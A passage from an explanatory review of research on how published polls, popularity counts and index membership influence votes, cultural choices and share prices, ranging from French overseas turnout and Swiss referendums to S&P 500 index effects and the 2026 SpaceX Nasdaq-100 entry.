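Telling voters about the bias reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. In the third experiment, voters saw polls that gave K an average of 74.5 percent. They predicted 68.7 percent, and K received about 65.5 percent, so they had corrected for roughly two-thirds of the exaggeration. There was no backlash against K, although some political scientists had predicted one once voters knew about the bias. The increase in K's vote share was statistically significant, but the increase in the number of elections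 K won was not.

### Why people follow the majority

Most surveys cannot show whether a voter who switches to the leading party wants to join the winners, trusts the crowd's judgment or fears wasting a vote. The laboratory elections separate these motives better. They had only two candidates, so nobody had a reason to vote tactically by abandoning a favourite who could not win. The informed voters already knew both candidates' quality, so they had nothing to learn about it from a poll. Yet in the first experiment, the share of their choices that went to K against their own financial interest more than doubled. Boukouras and colleagues suggest that some people simply like to vote for the likely winner.

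Once voters knew about the bias, informed voters almost stopped doing this. Most of the remaining six-point effect must therefore have come from uninformed voters, who still treated polls they knew to be skewed as evidence of quality. Boukouras and colleagues think voters started from the published figure and adjusted too little from it.

Tactical voting alone probably doesn't explain the results of Farjam's voting experiment. The effect was consistent across electoral systems, even though the incentive to vote tactically usually depends on the system. The leading option also gained at the expense of options with middling support, some of which may have had a realistic chance of winning.

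Another approach is to test which motives predict a change of vote. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, surveyed 1,007 Polish voters a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and just after it. They measured seven possible influences, including the need to belong, the wish to make one's vote count, concern for equality and political knowledge. The need to belong did not clearly predict a switch in either direction between trailing and leading parties. Only political knowledge clearly predicted a switch from a trailing party to a leading one. Each additional standard deviation in a voter's score on a political quiz was associated with about 39 percent lower odds of such a switch. Only concern for equality clearly predicted a switch the other way, with about 55 percent higher odds per standard deviation.

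The researchers conclude that underdog effects come from a sense of fairness, and bandwagon effects from a rough rule that the majority is probably right. But they counted every switch towards a leading party as a bandwagon effect, without checking whether polls influenced the switch. People who know little about politics may change their minds more readily for reasons unrelated to polls.

To test cause and effect, Lammers and colleagues asked about 200 Americans and 200 Europeans to imagine electing a board member for an organisation. Participants learned that either 90 or 10 percent of other voters shared their initial choice. Some then imagined that they had forgotten the details of the candidates, and others that they had decided it would be fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Americans whose candidate was trailing rated their likelihood of switching at 4.0 out of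 7 if they imagined forgetting and 2.9 if they imagined wanting to be fair. When their candidate was leading, the ratings were 2.4 for forgetting and 3.6 for fairness. The European results were similar but weaker. The two motives can therefore push people in opposite directions, but the researchers supplied the motives, so the experiment does not show how common either is among real voters.

### Opposite reactions in one total

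If some people join the majority and others leave it, the majority's share may hardly change. In the Polish survey, 64.1 percent of participants at first intended to vote for one of the two leading parties and 35.9 percent for a trailing one. Then 22.1 percent of the trailing parties' supporters switched to a leading party, which is 7.9 percent of the sample, and 14.4 percent of the leading parties' supporters switched to a trailing one, which is 9.2 percent of the sample. About one voter in six had switched, but the leading parties' combined share fell by only 1.3 points, to 62.8 percent.

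Even when chance decides who sees a poll, comparing group averages can miss opposite reactions that cancel out. The Dutch finding that plain results had no effect could mean that nobody reacted, or that equal numbers reacted in opposite ways. To tell these apart, researchers can record each person's preference beforehand and count the switches in each direction. Some people switch without seeing any poll, so researchers also need the same counts from an unexposed group, chosen at random and not shown the published result.

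People's own reports of whether a poll influenced them are unreliable. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) compared the perceived and actual effects of polls in two surveys, which together interviewed 1,001 people twice each. Participants underestimated a poll's effect on themselves when it had weakened their existing attitude, but not when it had strengthened it. This was true of both bandwagon and underdog effects.

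Experiments that record only a choice of party can also miss effects on turnout. Standard voting theory predicts that supporters of the smaller side will be keener to vote, because supporters of the larger side can rely on one another to do it. Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, tested this in a laboratory where voting cost money and participants knew how popular each candidate was. The majority's supporters voted more often than the theory predicted, and the minority's less often. The difference appeared abruptly around an even split, so turnout may respond most sharply to polls when a small change can decide the winner. The paper also cites an experiment by Großer and Schram in which publishing polls widened the gap in turnout between the two sides.

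### Eight markets for the same songs

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which figures people saw. In the Music Lab experiments, the participants' own choices produced the figures, so early choices could influence later ones. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A randomly chosen unexposed group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other visitors entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, visitors who saw the counts got a list with the most downloaded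 song at the top.

In all eight worlds of each experiment, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the unexposed group. The hits also differed between worlds. The researchers measured this by averaging the difference in each song's download share over all pairs of worlds and all songs. The average difference was larger than that between two random halves of the unexposed group, and larger still when the site ranked songs by popularity. The songs that the unexposed group liked best rarely did badly and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

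This is a problem for anyone who infers taste from choices. An observer with data from only one world would see a clear hit and might conclude that listeners preferred it to the other 47 songs. Data from more visitors to that world could not show that a different song had won in another. Salganik and colleagues used the unexposed group's downloads as their measure of quality, but even that was imperfect because those visitors had to choose what to play from names alone.

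The strongest effects came from the ranked list, where a song at the top had a high count and was also the first one a visitor saw. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, examined the original data and found that people strongly favoured songs in certain positions. The human response to popularity itself may therefore be much weaker than the second experiment suggests. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, report experimental evidence that social influence need not make a market unpredictable.

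Hashemi and colleagues split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the preferences of the unexposed group. The later half was closer to those preferences in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the random grid, the correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second, and with the ranked list it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that the songs had exactly the same order of popularity. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt describes how this can happen. Some people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, which makes it more popular and encourages others to choose it too.

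Language models were worse than people at correcting themselves. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design using 13 models and 12,960 simulated listeners from each. Each listener saw 48 titles of newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. On average, seeing earlier recommendations shifted the models' choices away from their independent judgments about nine times as far as people's when the order was random, and four times as far with a ranked list. The shift was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions. With the ranked list, the average change in correlation between the first and second halves was close to zero. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music and recommended songs instead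 of downloading them. Still, the result is a warning to developers who let language models see one another's ratings when evaluating content.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, found that showing people false download counts in such a market weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity and led them to download fewer songs overall.

But inflated counts do not always attract followers. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested them on real software packages for the programming language Python. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can give a project a "star", much like a "like" on social media. The researchers chose 100 of 622 new packages at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these. Afterwards, the packages with bought stars typically had 69 more stars than untreated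 ones, and the other 75 typically had 19 more. Over the following months, neither group had significantly more downloads than the untreated packages. In a second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate its public download count. Compared with 19,102 other packages, these attracted no detectable extra downloads.

Shen and Sood offer two explanations. Programmers have a reason to look beyond a package's popularity, because a bad package can break their own software, and many know that stars are for sale. They contrast their results with a field experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on a social news site, in which false upvotes led to more positive ratings, except on posts about information technology. However, the added stars and downloads were modest compared with what a commercial campaign would add, and download numbers vary enormously between packages.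 In their second experiment, Shen and Sood could not rule out an increase of as much as 73 percent in average downloads.

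## Natural experiments with polls in real elections

To measure how polls affect real votes, researchers need an election in which some voters know the standings and comparable voters do not. Until 2005, time zones created that situation in French presidential elections.

### Voting after the result

France's overseas territories vote in its presidential elections, and they used to vote on the same Sunday as the mainland. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced estimates of the result based on early counts and exit polls (surveys of people leaving polling stations). These estimates were usually within a point of the final figures. It was still morning in French Polynesia and early afternoon in the French Caribbean, so many people there could vote knowing who had won. Their votes could rarely change the outcome. In the second round of 1981, the winner led by about 1.25 million votes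 elsewhere, while the western territories had 470,000 registered voters. The government later moved the western territories' vote to Saturday, the day before the mainland's, and 2007 was the first presidential election on the new timetable.

*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses this reform to estimate how knowing the result affects turnout. Turnout rose all over France in 2007, so comparing the western territories before and after the reform would not isolate its effect. The paper therefore uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that the reform did not affect. That group was four eastern territories, including New Caledonia, where people had always voted before the mainland result came out.

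| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (reform applied) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern (no reform) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

If only the reform made the two groups change differently, it raised turnout by about 10 points. Using unrounded data, Morton and colleagues put the effect at 11 points, which means that knowing the result had kept about 11 in every 100 registered voters at home. Their full dataset covers both rounds of six presidential elections, from 1981 to 2012, in 96 mainland departments, the four eastern territories and five western ones. Estimates from these data range from 6 to 18 points, depending on how the model treats long-term trends and differences in population.

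The method is valid only if turnout would have changed equally in both groups without the reform. Nobody can observe this, but Morton and colleagues checked several ways it could fail. In 2002 the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round, which may have affected the territories differently. When they dropped the first round of that election, the estimate fell to 9 points and became less precise. They also ran the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1994, and then as if it had applied to the eastern territories. Neither test produced a significant effect.

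Turnout may instead have risen because people find it easier to vote on a Saturday. If so, it should also have jumped in parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own representatives and the mainland result matters less. The estimated increase there was 4 points, with a standard error of 5. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the standard error is too large to rule out an effect of 10 points.

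The study's main limitation is that only five territories changed their voting day, and the data include only two presidential elections after the change. Still, turnout jumped in all five, which are spread from the Caribbean to the Pacific, so a single local event is unlikely to explain the increase.

The same study is much less convincing on how people voted. Morton and colleagues report a bandwagon effect because leads in the western territories tracked leads on the mainland before the reform but not after it. Each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead in the west that was about 1.2 points larger before 2005 and about 4 points smaller afterwards. But the later figure comes from only four rounds of voting. Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, led both rounds in 2007, and François Hollande, on the left, led both in 2012 by smaller margins. If the western territories lean left, they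 would produce the same pattern without any bandwagon effect. The earlier figure is also unstable, rising from 1.2 to 7.5 when the researchers leave out two lopsided rounds.

### Leaks on the mainland

French law forbids publishing exit polls before the last mainland polling stations close, but it does not bind Belgian and Swiss media, whose websites French voters can read. In *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, Grillo and Raiber (2024) studied such leaks in the run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. They estimate that turnout fell by 1.1 points after the leak, a tenth of the effect in the overseas territories.

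Their estimate is a triple difference. Turnout can change late in the day for many reasons, so they compared the late-day change in the second round with that in the first. Second rounds may also have their own late-day pattern, so they then compared 2017 with 2022. The fall in turnout was larger in departments near the Belgian border, where people may be more likely to follow Belgian news. An earlier version, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* (2022), put the fall at 3 to 4 points but noted similar trends in previous elections, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

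Part of the gap between 11 points and 1.1 arises because both figures are shares of all registered voters, but in 2017 only people who had not yet voted when the leak appeared could react to it. If a tenth of registered voters would normally have voted after that point, a fall of 1.1 points means that 11 percent of them stayed home. In the western territories in 2002, 46 percent voted, and Morton and colleagues estimate that about 57 percent would have voted had they not known the result, so about 19 percent of would-be voters stayed home. On this measure, the overseas effect is less than twice the 2017 effect, although the true ratio depends on how many people vote late.

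The information was also weaker in 2017. Overseas voters had heard a near-certain result on national television, whereas mainland voters had to find a foreign report or hear about one from someone else. And the leak added little to what they knew, because opinion polls already showed Macron well placed to win, as Fortune's *Emmanuel Macron Favored as France Votes for New President* (2017) reported on election day.

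The comparison with 2022 may understate the effect, because Belgian media leaked figures that year too. According to the International Business Times, the newspaper La Libre and the broadcaster RTBF reported Macron at 55 to 58 percent three hours before polling stations in big cities closed. If those leaks also kept people at home, the triple difference measures only the additional effect of the 2017 leaks.

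Grillo and Raiber found no bandwagon effect, but they report suggestive evidence of an underdog effect. It may have reduced Macron's winning margin by up to one point, in an election he won by more than 30 points.

### When the race looks close

French voters who saw these figures learned that the race was over or nearly over. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) uses Swiss referendums to study how people respond to news that a vote is close. It examines the canton of Geneva, where about 90 percent of voters send their ballots by post and officials record how many arrive each day. The last national poll usually appears 11 days before the vote. If a close poll raises turnout, ballots should arrive faster just after its release, but not before.

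Across 52 voting days, the researchers measured how close a poll was by the share of support for the trailing side, which averaged about 38 percent. When that share was one standard deviation (about 7.7 points) higher, turnout among people who had not yet voted was about 0.4 points higher on each of the three days after the poll's release, with no such difference before it. Campaigns also placed more newspaper advertisements after a close poll, but only from the third day, too late to explain the initial rise in turnout. Turnout stayed higher up to the day of the vote, so the polls did not merely lead people to vote sooner, though the evidence for this lasting increase is weaker.

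Bursztyn and colleagues also compared referendums before and after national polls began in 1998. People can guess how close a referendum will be by talking to their neighbours if their municipality usually votes like the rest of the country, but not if local opinion is unusual. Before 1998, when the national result was one standard deviation closer, turnout was 1.7 percentage points higher in the more typical municipalities and 0.7 points higher in the unusual ones. After polls began, the figures were 2.5 and 2.7 points. The unusual municipalities caught up, which suggests that polls affect turnout because people learn from them how close the vote is.

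Earlier field experiments had found no such effect. Researchers told randomly chosen voters that an election was close, and those voters were no more likely to turn out than others. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people in the comparison groups had probably learned the same thing from the news. This is a general problem for experiments on published information. Random assignment isolates the effect of one extra message, but a poll that everyone hears about may have a larger effect, partly because people discuss it.

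Laboratory elections avoid this problem because the researchers control what participants know. In *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, Großer and Schram found that polls raised turnout, and that floating voters accounted for the entire increase. Turnout was very high when the polls showed equal support.

*Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats* (Alabrese and Fetzer, 2024) compares British constituencies across the general elections from 1983 to 2017. Turnout was lower when national polls showed a wide gap between Labour and the Conservatives, especially in seats that one party had won easily at the previous election. The association with national polls alone is modest. When the gap was one standard deviation wider, turnout was between 0.1 and 1 percentage point lower, depending on how long before the election the polls appeared. The data cover only nine elections,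 so other differences between them could explain some of this. Comparing safe and contested seats within the same election is more informative, because voters in both saw the same national polls.

### Which side gains

A close poll can change the result if it brings out one side more than the other, and in Switzerland it seems to have helped the side that was behind. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated each municipality's support for the trailing side from its votes for the parties that backed that side, then compared municipalities where this support differed by 20 percentage points. When a poll was closer by one standard deviation, the difference in turnout between these municipalities grew by about a quarter of a point, and the difference in the trailing side's vote share grew by about 1.3 points.

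These effects are small, but they can change the result of a very close referendum. The researchers simulated all 57 votes with national polls between 1998 and 2019. If no poll had shown an unusually close race, three results would have changed, including two on immigration. If every poll had shown a race one standard deviation closer, four other results would have changed. The simulations are less secure than the Geneva findings because they rely on comparisons between municipalities rather than on the timing of ballots, and campaigners may have worked harder in the trailing side's strongholds when a vote was close.

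Alabrese and Fetzer found a similar pattern in Britain. When the party that held a seat was behind in the national polls, it tended to do better in that seat, particularly if the seat was safe. But the side that is ahead can also gain. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a field experiment in South Africa that found a bandwagon effect, and in a laboratory study by Hizen and colleagues, the majority's supporters voted more often than theory predicted.

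### India's ban on exit polls

Some Indian states vote in several phases over days or weeks. Exit polls from an early phase could reach people who had yet to vote, until a law passed in 2009 banned publishing them before the final phase ended. Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?*, compared states that always voted in phases with states that always voted on a single day, where exit polls came too late to affect the vote. The table gives their main estimates of how the ban changed vote shares.

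| Candidates | State elections | National elections |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | +2.9 points | +3.5 points |
| Runner-up | +0.7 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Third place and below | −2.9 points | −4.8 points |

The researchers measured what happened when exit polls disappeared. Winners did better without them, so exit polls had apparently been reducing the front-runner's vote, which is the opposite of a bandwagon effect. The published article, *Voting for the underdog or jumping on the bandwagon?* (2020), reports an effect in the same direction.

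Chatterjee and Kamal call this suggestive evidence of underdog voting, but the gains from exit polls went to minor candidates, not the runner-up. They propose that some people protest by voting for a candidate who has little chance of winning. Voters give up less by doing this when the result already looks settled.

The Indian evidence is weaker than the French evidence on turnout. In the state elections, Bihar was the only state that voted in phases, so anything else that changed there could look like an effect of the ban. Bihar's governing coalition won a landslide in 2010, which would have raised winners' shares even without the ban. The estimates also depend heavily on adjustments for population, literacy and other characteristics. Without them, the winner's gain in state elections falls to 0.7 points, and minor candidates gain votes instead of losing them.

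The national comparison covers many more states, but only one of its five elections, in 2014, came after the ban. Another, in 1998, took place under earlier guidelines that also prohibited exit polls during voting. The ban appears to have raised turnout by 4.7 points in state elections, but had no clear effect on turnout in national ones.

### Who votes and how they vote

The best evidence from real elections is that polls affect whether people vote, which can change a result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 520 of 1,000 eligible people prefer party A, 480 prefer party B, and 60 percent of each group normally vote. A wins by 312 votes to 288. If a poll makes A's victory look safe and turnout among A's supporters falls to 55 percent, A loses by 286 votes to 288, although 52 percent of the electorate still prefers it. Measuring only party preference would have shown no effect of the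 poll.

If turnout falls to 50 percent on both sides, A still wins with 52 percent, and nobody could tell from the result that the poll kept 100 people at home. This could describe much of what happened in the French territories, where the evidence for lower turnout is far stronger than the evidence for a change in vote shares.

The effect of a poll on turnout also depends on where the race stands. Raising a party's published figure from 44 to 50 percent makes a two-party race look closer, while raising it from 50 to 56 makes it look less close. If people are more likely to vote when a race looks close, the first change increases turnout and the second reduces it. An experiment that averages over both kinds of change could therefore find no effect on turnout, even if voters reacted strongly to every poll they saw.

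## Price effects of index funds and of published trading strategies

The Standard and Poor's 500 (S&P 500) is a stock index that measures how the shares of large American companies are performing. An index fund promises investors the same return as the index, so it holds the same shares in the same proportions, whether or not they are good value. When a committee at S&P adds a company to the index, every fund that tracks the index must buy that company's shares, whereas voters can ignore a poll. By 2011 index investing was so popular that Wurgler (2011) described it as generating new stock market phenomena. The best known is the index effect, the abnormal change in a share's price when it joins or leaves an index.

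Most large indexes weight companies by market value, which weakens the feedback loop between an index and its prices. If a share's price rises after a fund has bought it, the fund's holding grows in value along with the share's weight in the index, so the fund doesn't need to buy more. The forced purchase mostly happens once, when the company joins the index. But a higher price also makes a company more likely to qualify for the index, which complicates the evidence.

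### What a forced purchase does to a price

Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each, and index funds must buy 7 million of them. The price has to rise until other holders are willing to sell that many. If each 1 percent rise persuades them to sell 2 percent of the company's shares, the price must rise by 3.5 percent, to $51.75. If each 1 percent rise persuades them to sell only 0.5 percent, it must rise by 14 percent, to $57. In general,

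$$\text{price change} = M \times D,$$

where $D$ is the percentage of the company that the funds must buy and $M$, the multiplier, is the percentage price rise caused by buying 1 percent of it. $M$ is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. If markets were perfectly efficient, $M$ would be close to zero. The purchase says nothing new about the company's profits, so other investors should be happy to sell as soon as the price exceeds what they think the company is worth.

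Researchers measure the index effect with event studies, which average the price changes around many events of the same kind. The abnormal return is a share's return minus the return of a benchmark over the same days. If a company's shares rise 6 percent around the time it joins the S&P 500, while the index rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is 5 percent. Some of that may be due to other news about the company that week. Averaging over a hundred additions removes most of this noise, but not the effect of anything the added companies have in common, such as strong recent profits.

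### A lasting rise or a passing one

In 1986 Andrei Shleifer, and separately Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel, found that shares joining the S&P 500 rose about 3 percent more than the market around the announcement. Shleifer found that the rise lasted, which suggests that demand from index funds had raised the price permanently, but Harris and Gurel found that prices fell back once the funds had finished buying. Shleifer also noted that the rise was smaller before 1976, when less money tracked the index, as one would expect if index funds caused it.

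Other researchers proposed that investors take selection for the index as a good sign about the company, or that selection draws more attention to its shares. Kasch and Sarkar (2011), in *Is There an S&P 500 Index Effect?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offered the simpler explanation that S&P tends to pick companies already doing well. They studied 403 companies that joined between 1989 and 2009. In the two years before joining, the companies' market value rose by 56 percent on average, after adjusting for the market as a whole. Their earnings per share grew by about 57 percent over the fiscal year before joining and the year of joining. Kasch and Sarkar found that shares of companies with similar recent performance that did not join rose by a similar amount over the same period. They concluded that joining the index has no permanent effect on a company's value.

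This is a serious objection to Shleifer's finding of a lasting rise, but not to the short-lived jump, and Kasch and Sarkar say their results support Harris and Gurel. The comparison also has a weakness, because fast-growing companies outside the index may be candidates to join it. If traders bought their shares for that reason, the index affected the comparison group too.

The rise does not seem to have disappeared quickly in the years when it was largest. In a 2022 draft of their study of the index effect, Greenwood and Sammon found that in the early 1990s the abnormal return peaked at 7.5 percent six days after the announcement. It fell to 6 percent by the fifteenth trading day and stayed near that level for the next 85. Without a comparison to similar companies outside the index, though, these figures can't show whether index membership caused the part that lasted.

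### Why the effect shrank

*The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025), the published version of that study, reports that the average abnormal return on joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4 percent in the 1990s to less than 1 percent over the past decade. Companies leaving the index had large negative returns in the 1990s, but an average return of only 0.1 percent between 2010 and 2020. As indexed money grew, the share of a joining company that index funds bought rose from close to zero in the early 1990s to more than 6 percent by 2020. With a constant multiplier, this extra buying should have made the effect larger.

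In a 2024 manuscript of the study, Greenwood and Sammon test four explanations. One is that the companies added to the index have changed. They are now smaller relative to the whole index than in the 1980s, and smaller additions tend to have smaller price effects. But after adjusting for size, trading volume, analyst coverage and how risky it is to bet against the share, the price effect still fell by 5.6 percentage points between the 1990s and the 2010s, compared with 6.6 before the adjustment.

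Another explanation is that other index funds now often sell the shares that S&P 500 funds need to buy. Most companies that join the S&P 500 move up from the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies, and funds that track the MidCap must sell a company's shares when it leaves. Between 2010 and 2020, index funds' net purchase was only 0.3 percent of a company's value if it moved up from the MidCap, compared with 5.6 percent if it did not.

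| Period | Moved up from the MidCap | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | +6.7% | +10.2% |
| 2000s | +2.7% | +8.8% |
| 2010–2020 | −1.8% | +5.4% |

The overall average for the last period is close to zero partly because it combines a fall for one group with a rise for the other. Greenwood and Sammon attribute the 5.4 percent to the carmaker Tesla, the largest addition ever, which rose 53 percent between the announcement and its entry in 2020. But Tesla was one of about 57 companies in that group, so it added only about one point to the average. For companies that funds actually have to buy in bulk, the effect has shrunk by only about half.

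Additions may also have become easier to predict, so that traders buy before the announcement and the price rises earlier, but the evidence is mixed. Over the 100 trading days before the announcement, joining companies beat the market by 9.6 percent in the 1990s and 18.7 percent in the 2010s. This could be because traders anticipated the additions, or because S&P increasingly picked shares that had already risen. Over the last 20 of those days, when anticipatory buying would probably be heaviest, their lead rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percent. Guessing the next addition also remains hard, because joining companies rank, on average, around fiftieth by size among those outside the index.

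The explanations Greenwood and Sammon stress most are moves from the MidCap and other investors' much greater willingness to sell to index funds. After allowing for the smaller net purchases, they estimate that the multiplier fell from 6.75 in the late 1990s to 0.37 in 2010–2020. For companies that did not come from the MidCap, the figures above imply a multiplier of about 1, still far lower than in the 1990s. Cheaper trading explains only part of the fall, because most of the drop in trading costs came before the index effect faded. Banks now have specialised teams for trading around index changes, and index providers publish changes in advance, so buyers and sellers can trade on the same day. According to the 2022 draft, the day of the change accounted for 15 percent of trading in the surrounding two months in the 1990s and almost 30 percent in the 2010s.

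The sellers appear to be mostly other professional investors. In 2020, index funds bought an average of 7.5 percent of the shares of a company joining the index, but total institutional ownership rose by less than 1 percent. Active mutual funds bought and sold in roughly equal amounts, so the likely sellers are hedge funds, pension funds and endowments. But Sammon and Shim (2024) look at index funds' buying in general and find that the companies themselves supply the shares, almost one for one, mainly by paying employees in stock. Both results can be true, because companies issue shares to employees steadily, while index funds need millions of shares at once when a company joins an index.

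*The Flattening Demand Curves* (Aghaee 2023) supports the idea of more willing sellers with a different method. When a large company replaces a small one in an index, index funds have to sell a little of everything else they hold. These sales reflect no news about the companies whose shares are sold, so the objection that S&P picks winners doesn't apply. Aghaee finds that prices have become less sensitive to such trades over two decades, because betting against mispriced shares has become less risky.

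Outside the S&P 500, the decline is less clear. Greenwood and Sammon find that the abnormal return on joining the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell from 3.9 percent in the 1990s to 2.0 percent in the 2010s, but this difference could be due to chance. For an S&P index of small companies, the return stayed at around 6 percent. But when they pool several such indexes, they find a statistically significant decline of 4.2 percentage points from the 2000s to the 2010s.

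### How traders correct the price

In the earlier example, index funds need 7 million shares of a company priced at $50, and the price rises to $57 because holders are reluctant to sell. If traders learn about this months ahead, they can buy shares early and sell them to the funds later. If that is all they do, the price rises earlier but just as far, because the shares still come from the same reluctant holders. Buying slowly may reduce the rise a little, since it gives traders time to find the holders who are most willing to sell.

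The rise shrinks if some investors sell because they think the price is too high. Suppose a group believes the company is worth $50 and can supply all 7 million shares, either from their own holdings or by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. At $57 they would expect to make $7 a share before costs, so other investors would offer to sell for less. If the costs and risks of the trade come to 60 cents a share, competition will push the price down to about $50.60, which is just enough to cover them. The index effect then falls from 14 percent to 1.2 percent.

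Earlier buying explains some of the apparent decline in the multiplier, but most of the decline remains, which suggests real correction. When Greenwood and Sammon started measuring 20 days before the announcement, to include early buying, the multiplier fell by a factor of about 7 between the 1990s and the 2010s, rather than about 20.

This kind of correction depends on investors having an estimate of a company's worth that does not come from the index, based for example on its earnings or the prices of similar companies. They must also expect to make money by acting on that estimate. It is unclear whether anyone has a comparable estimate and incentive when the thing being measured is people's values. Even in the stock market, traders can sometimes make more by joining a rise than by betting against it, which is central to Soros's account of booms. The correction was also slow. S&P 500 additions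 go back to 1957 and researchers documented the price effect in 1986, but the effect did not fade until the 2010s. Greenwood and Sammon say they do not know why it took so long.

### Fast entry and SpaceX

If traders need time to gather shares for the funds, adding a company at short notice should have a larger effect on its price. The indexes of the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) offer a test, because they can admit a newly listed company after only five trading days. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* reports that more than $3 trillion in funds run by the investment company Vanguard track these indexes. Chris Murray and Marco Sammon studied the early additions in *Primary Capital Market Transactions and Index Funds* (2026). Mellon's *Market Observations* summarises their results: fast-tracked shares rose 5 percent more than expected around their entry, and most of this extra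 rise faded in the following weeks. Lamont's *Special treatment for the SpaceX IPO?* adds that prices fell by as much as 10 percent in the months after entry, so index investors had bought at a high price.

Murray and Sammon found that companies raised 6 percent more money from their initial sale of shares when they could enter the index after five days. Buyers in the initial sale paid more because they knew that index funds would soon have to buy. Their anticipation made the price rise happen earlier, on the day of the sale, but did not eliminate it.

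In 2026, as several enormous companies prepared to list, Nasdaq shortened its waiting period for the Nasdaq-100. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (30 March 2026) reported that the largest newly listed companies would be able to join after 15 trading days instead of at least three months. The case for the change is that an index without one of the country's biggest companies gives a distorted picture of the market. Lamont, a portfolio manager, had argued against the proposal, saying that 15 days is too short for traders to work out what a company is worth. Betting against a new share is difficult in its first days, and the banks that sold it often support its price for the first month.

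He also objected to admitting companies with few tradable shares. In August 2023 the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast listed with about 1 percent of its shares tradable. Its share price rose by around 700 percent, and the company was briefly worth almost $200 billion. Lamont calculated that its market value at the time would have been high enough for fast entry under Nasdaq's proposal. The share price was $17.21 on the fifteenth day and later fell to around $3. Nasdaq's final rule admits such companies but gives them a smaller weight.

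SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold its shares at $135, and they opened at $150 when trading began on 12 June 2026. According to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026), they rose by roughly 50 percent in three days, then lost almost all of that gain within days. On 26 June Nasdaq confirmed that SpaceX would join the Nasdaq 100 on 7 July, as Birmingham Star's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost* reported.

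According to Quartz, J.P. Morgan estimated that SpaceX would make up about 1.3 percent of the index and that index funds would have to buy $4.3 billion of its shares. The products tracking the index held around $800 billion, and 1.3 percent of that is over $10 billion, so estimates of the forced purchase can differ by more than a factor of two. Even the lower figure was about 4 percent of SpaceX's tradable shares, which were worth only about $100 billion, although the whole company was worth more than $2 trillion. With a multiplier between 0.37 and 1, the range suggested by the S&P 500 data for 2010–2020, buying that many shares would raise the price by 1.6 to 4.3 percent.

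On the morning of 7 July the shares fell by nearly 6 percent, to about $151, close to where they had started trading. The forced purchases may still have had an effect. Many index funds buy at the end of the day before a change takes effect, so the fall could be the kind of reversal that Harris and Gurel found. Traders had also known about the rule since March, so the expected purchases may have raised the price from the first day of trading. The fall may also have been unrelated to the index. The price had ranged between $147.11 and $225.64 since listing, so an effect of a few percent would be impossible to detect from this share alone.

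The forced buying continued after 7 July. *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX Whether They Want It* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a quarterly index adjustment in September required funds to buy more SpaceX shares. Employees and early investors, who could not sell at first, were gradually becoming free to do so, which would push the price down. Morningstar, which owns CRSP, predicted in *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026) that the end of such restrictions would affect the CRSP indexes more than a giant company's first entry. S&P kept its old rules, under which SpaceX needs a year on the market and four profitable quarters in a row to join the S&P 500.

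### Strategies that fade after publication

Publishing research on share prices can weaken the patterns it describes in the same way. Researchers have published many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. If enough people then buy the favoured shares, their prices rise and later buyers earn less. Alpha Architect's *disappearing index effect* treats the fading of the index effect as an example of this.

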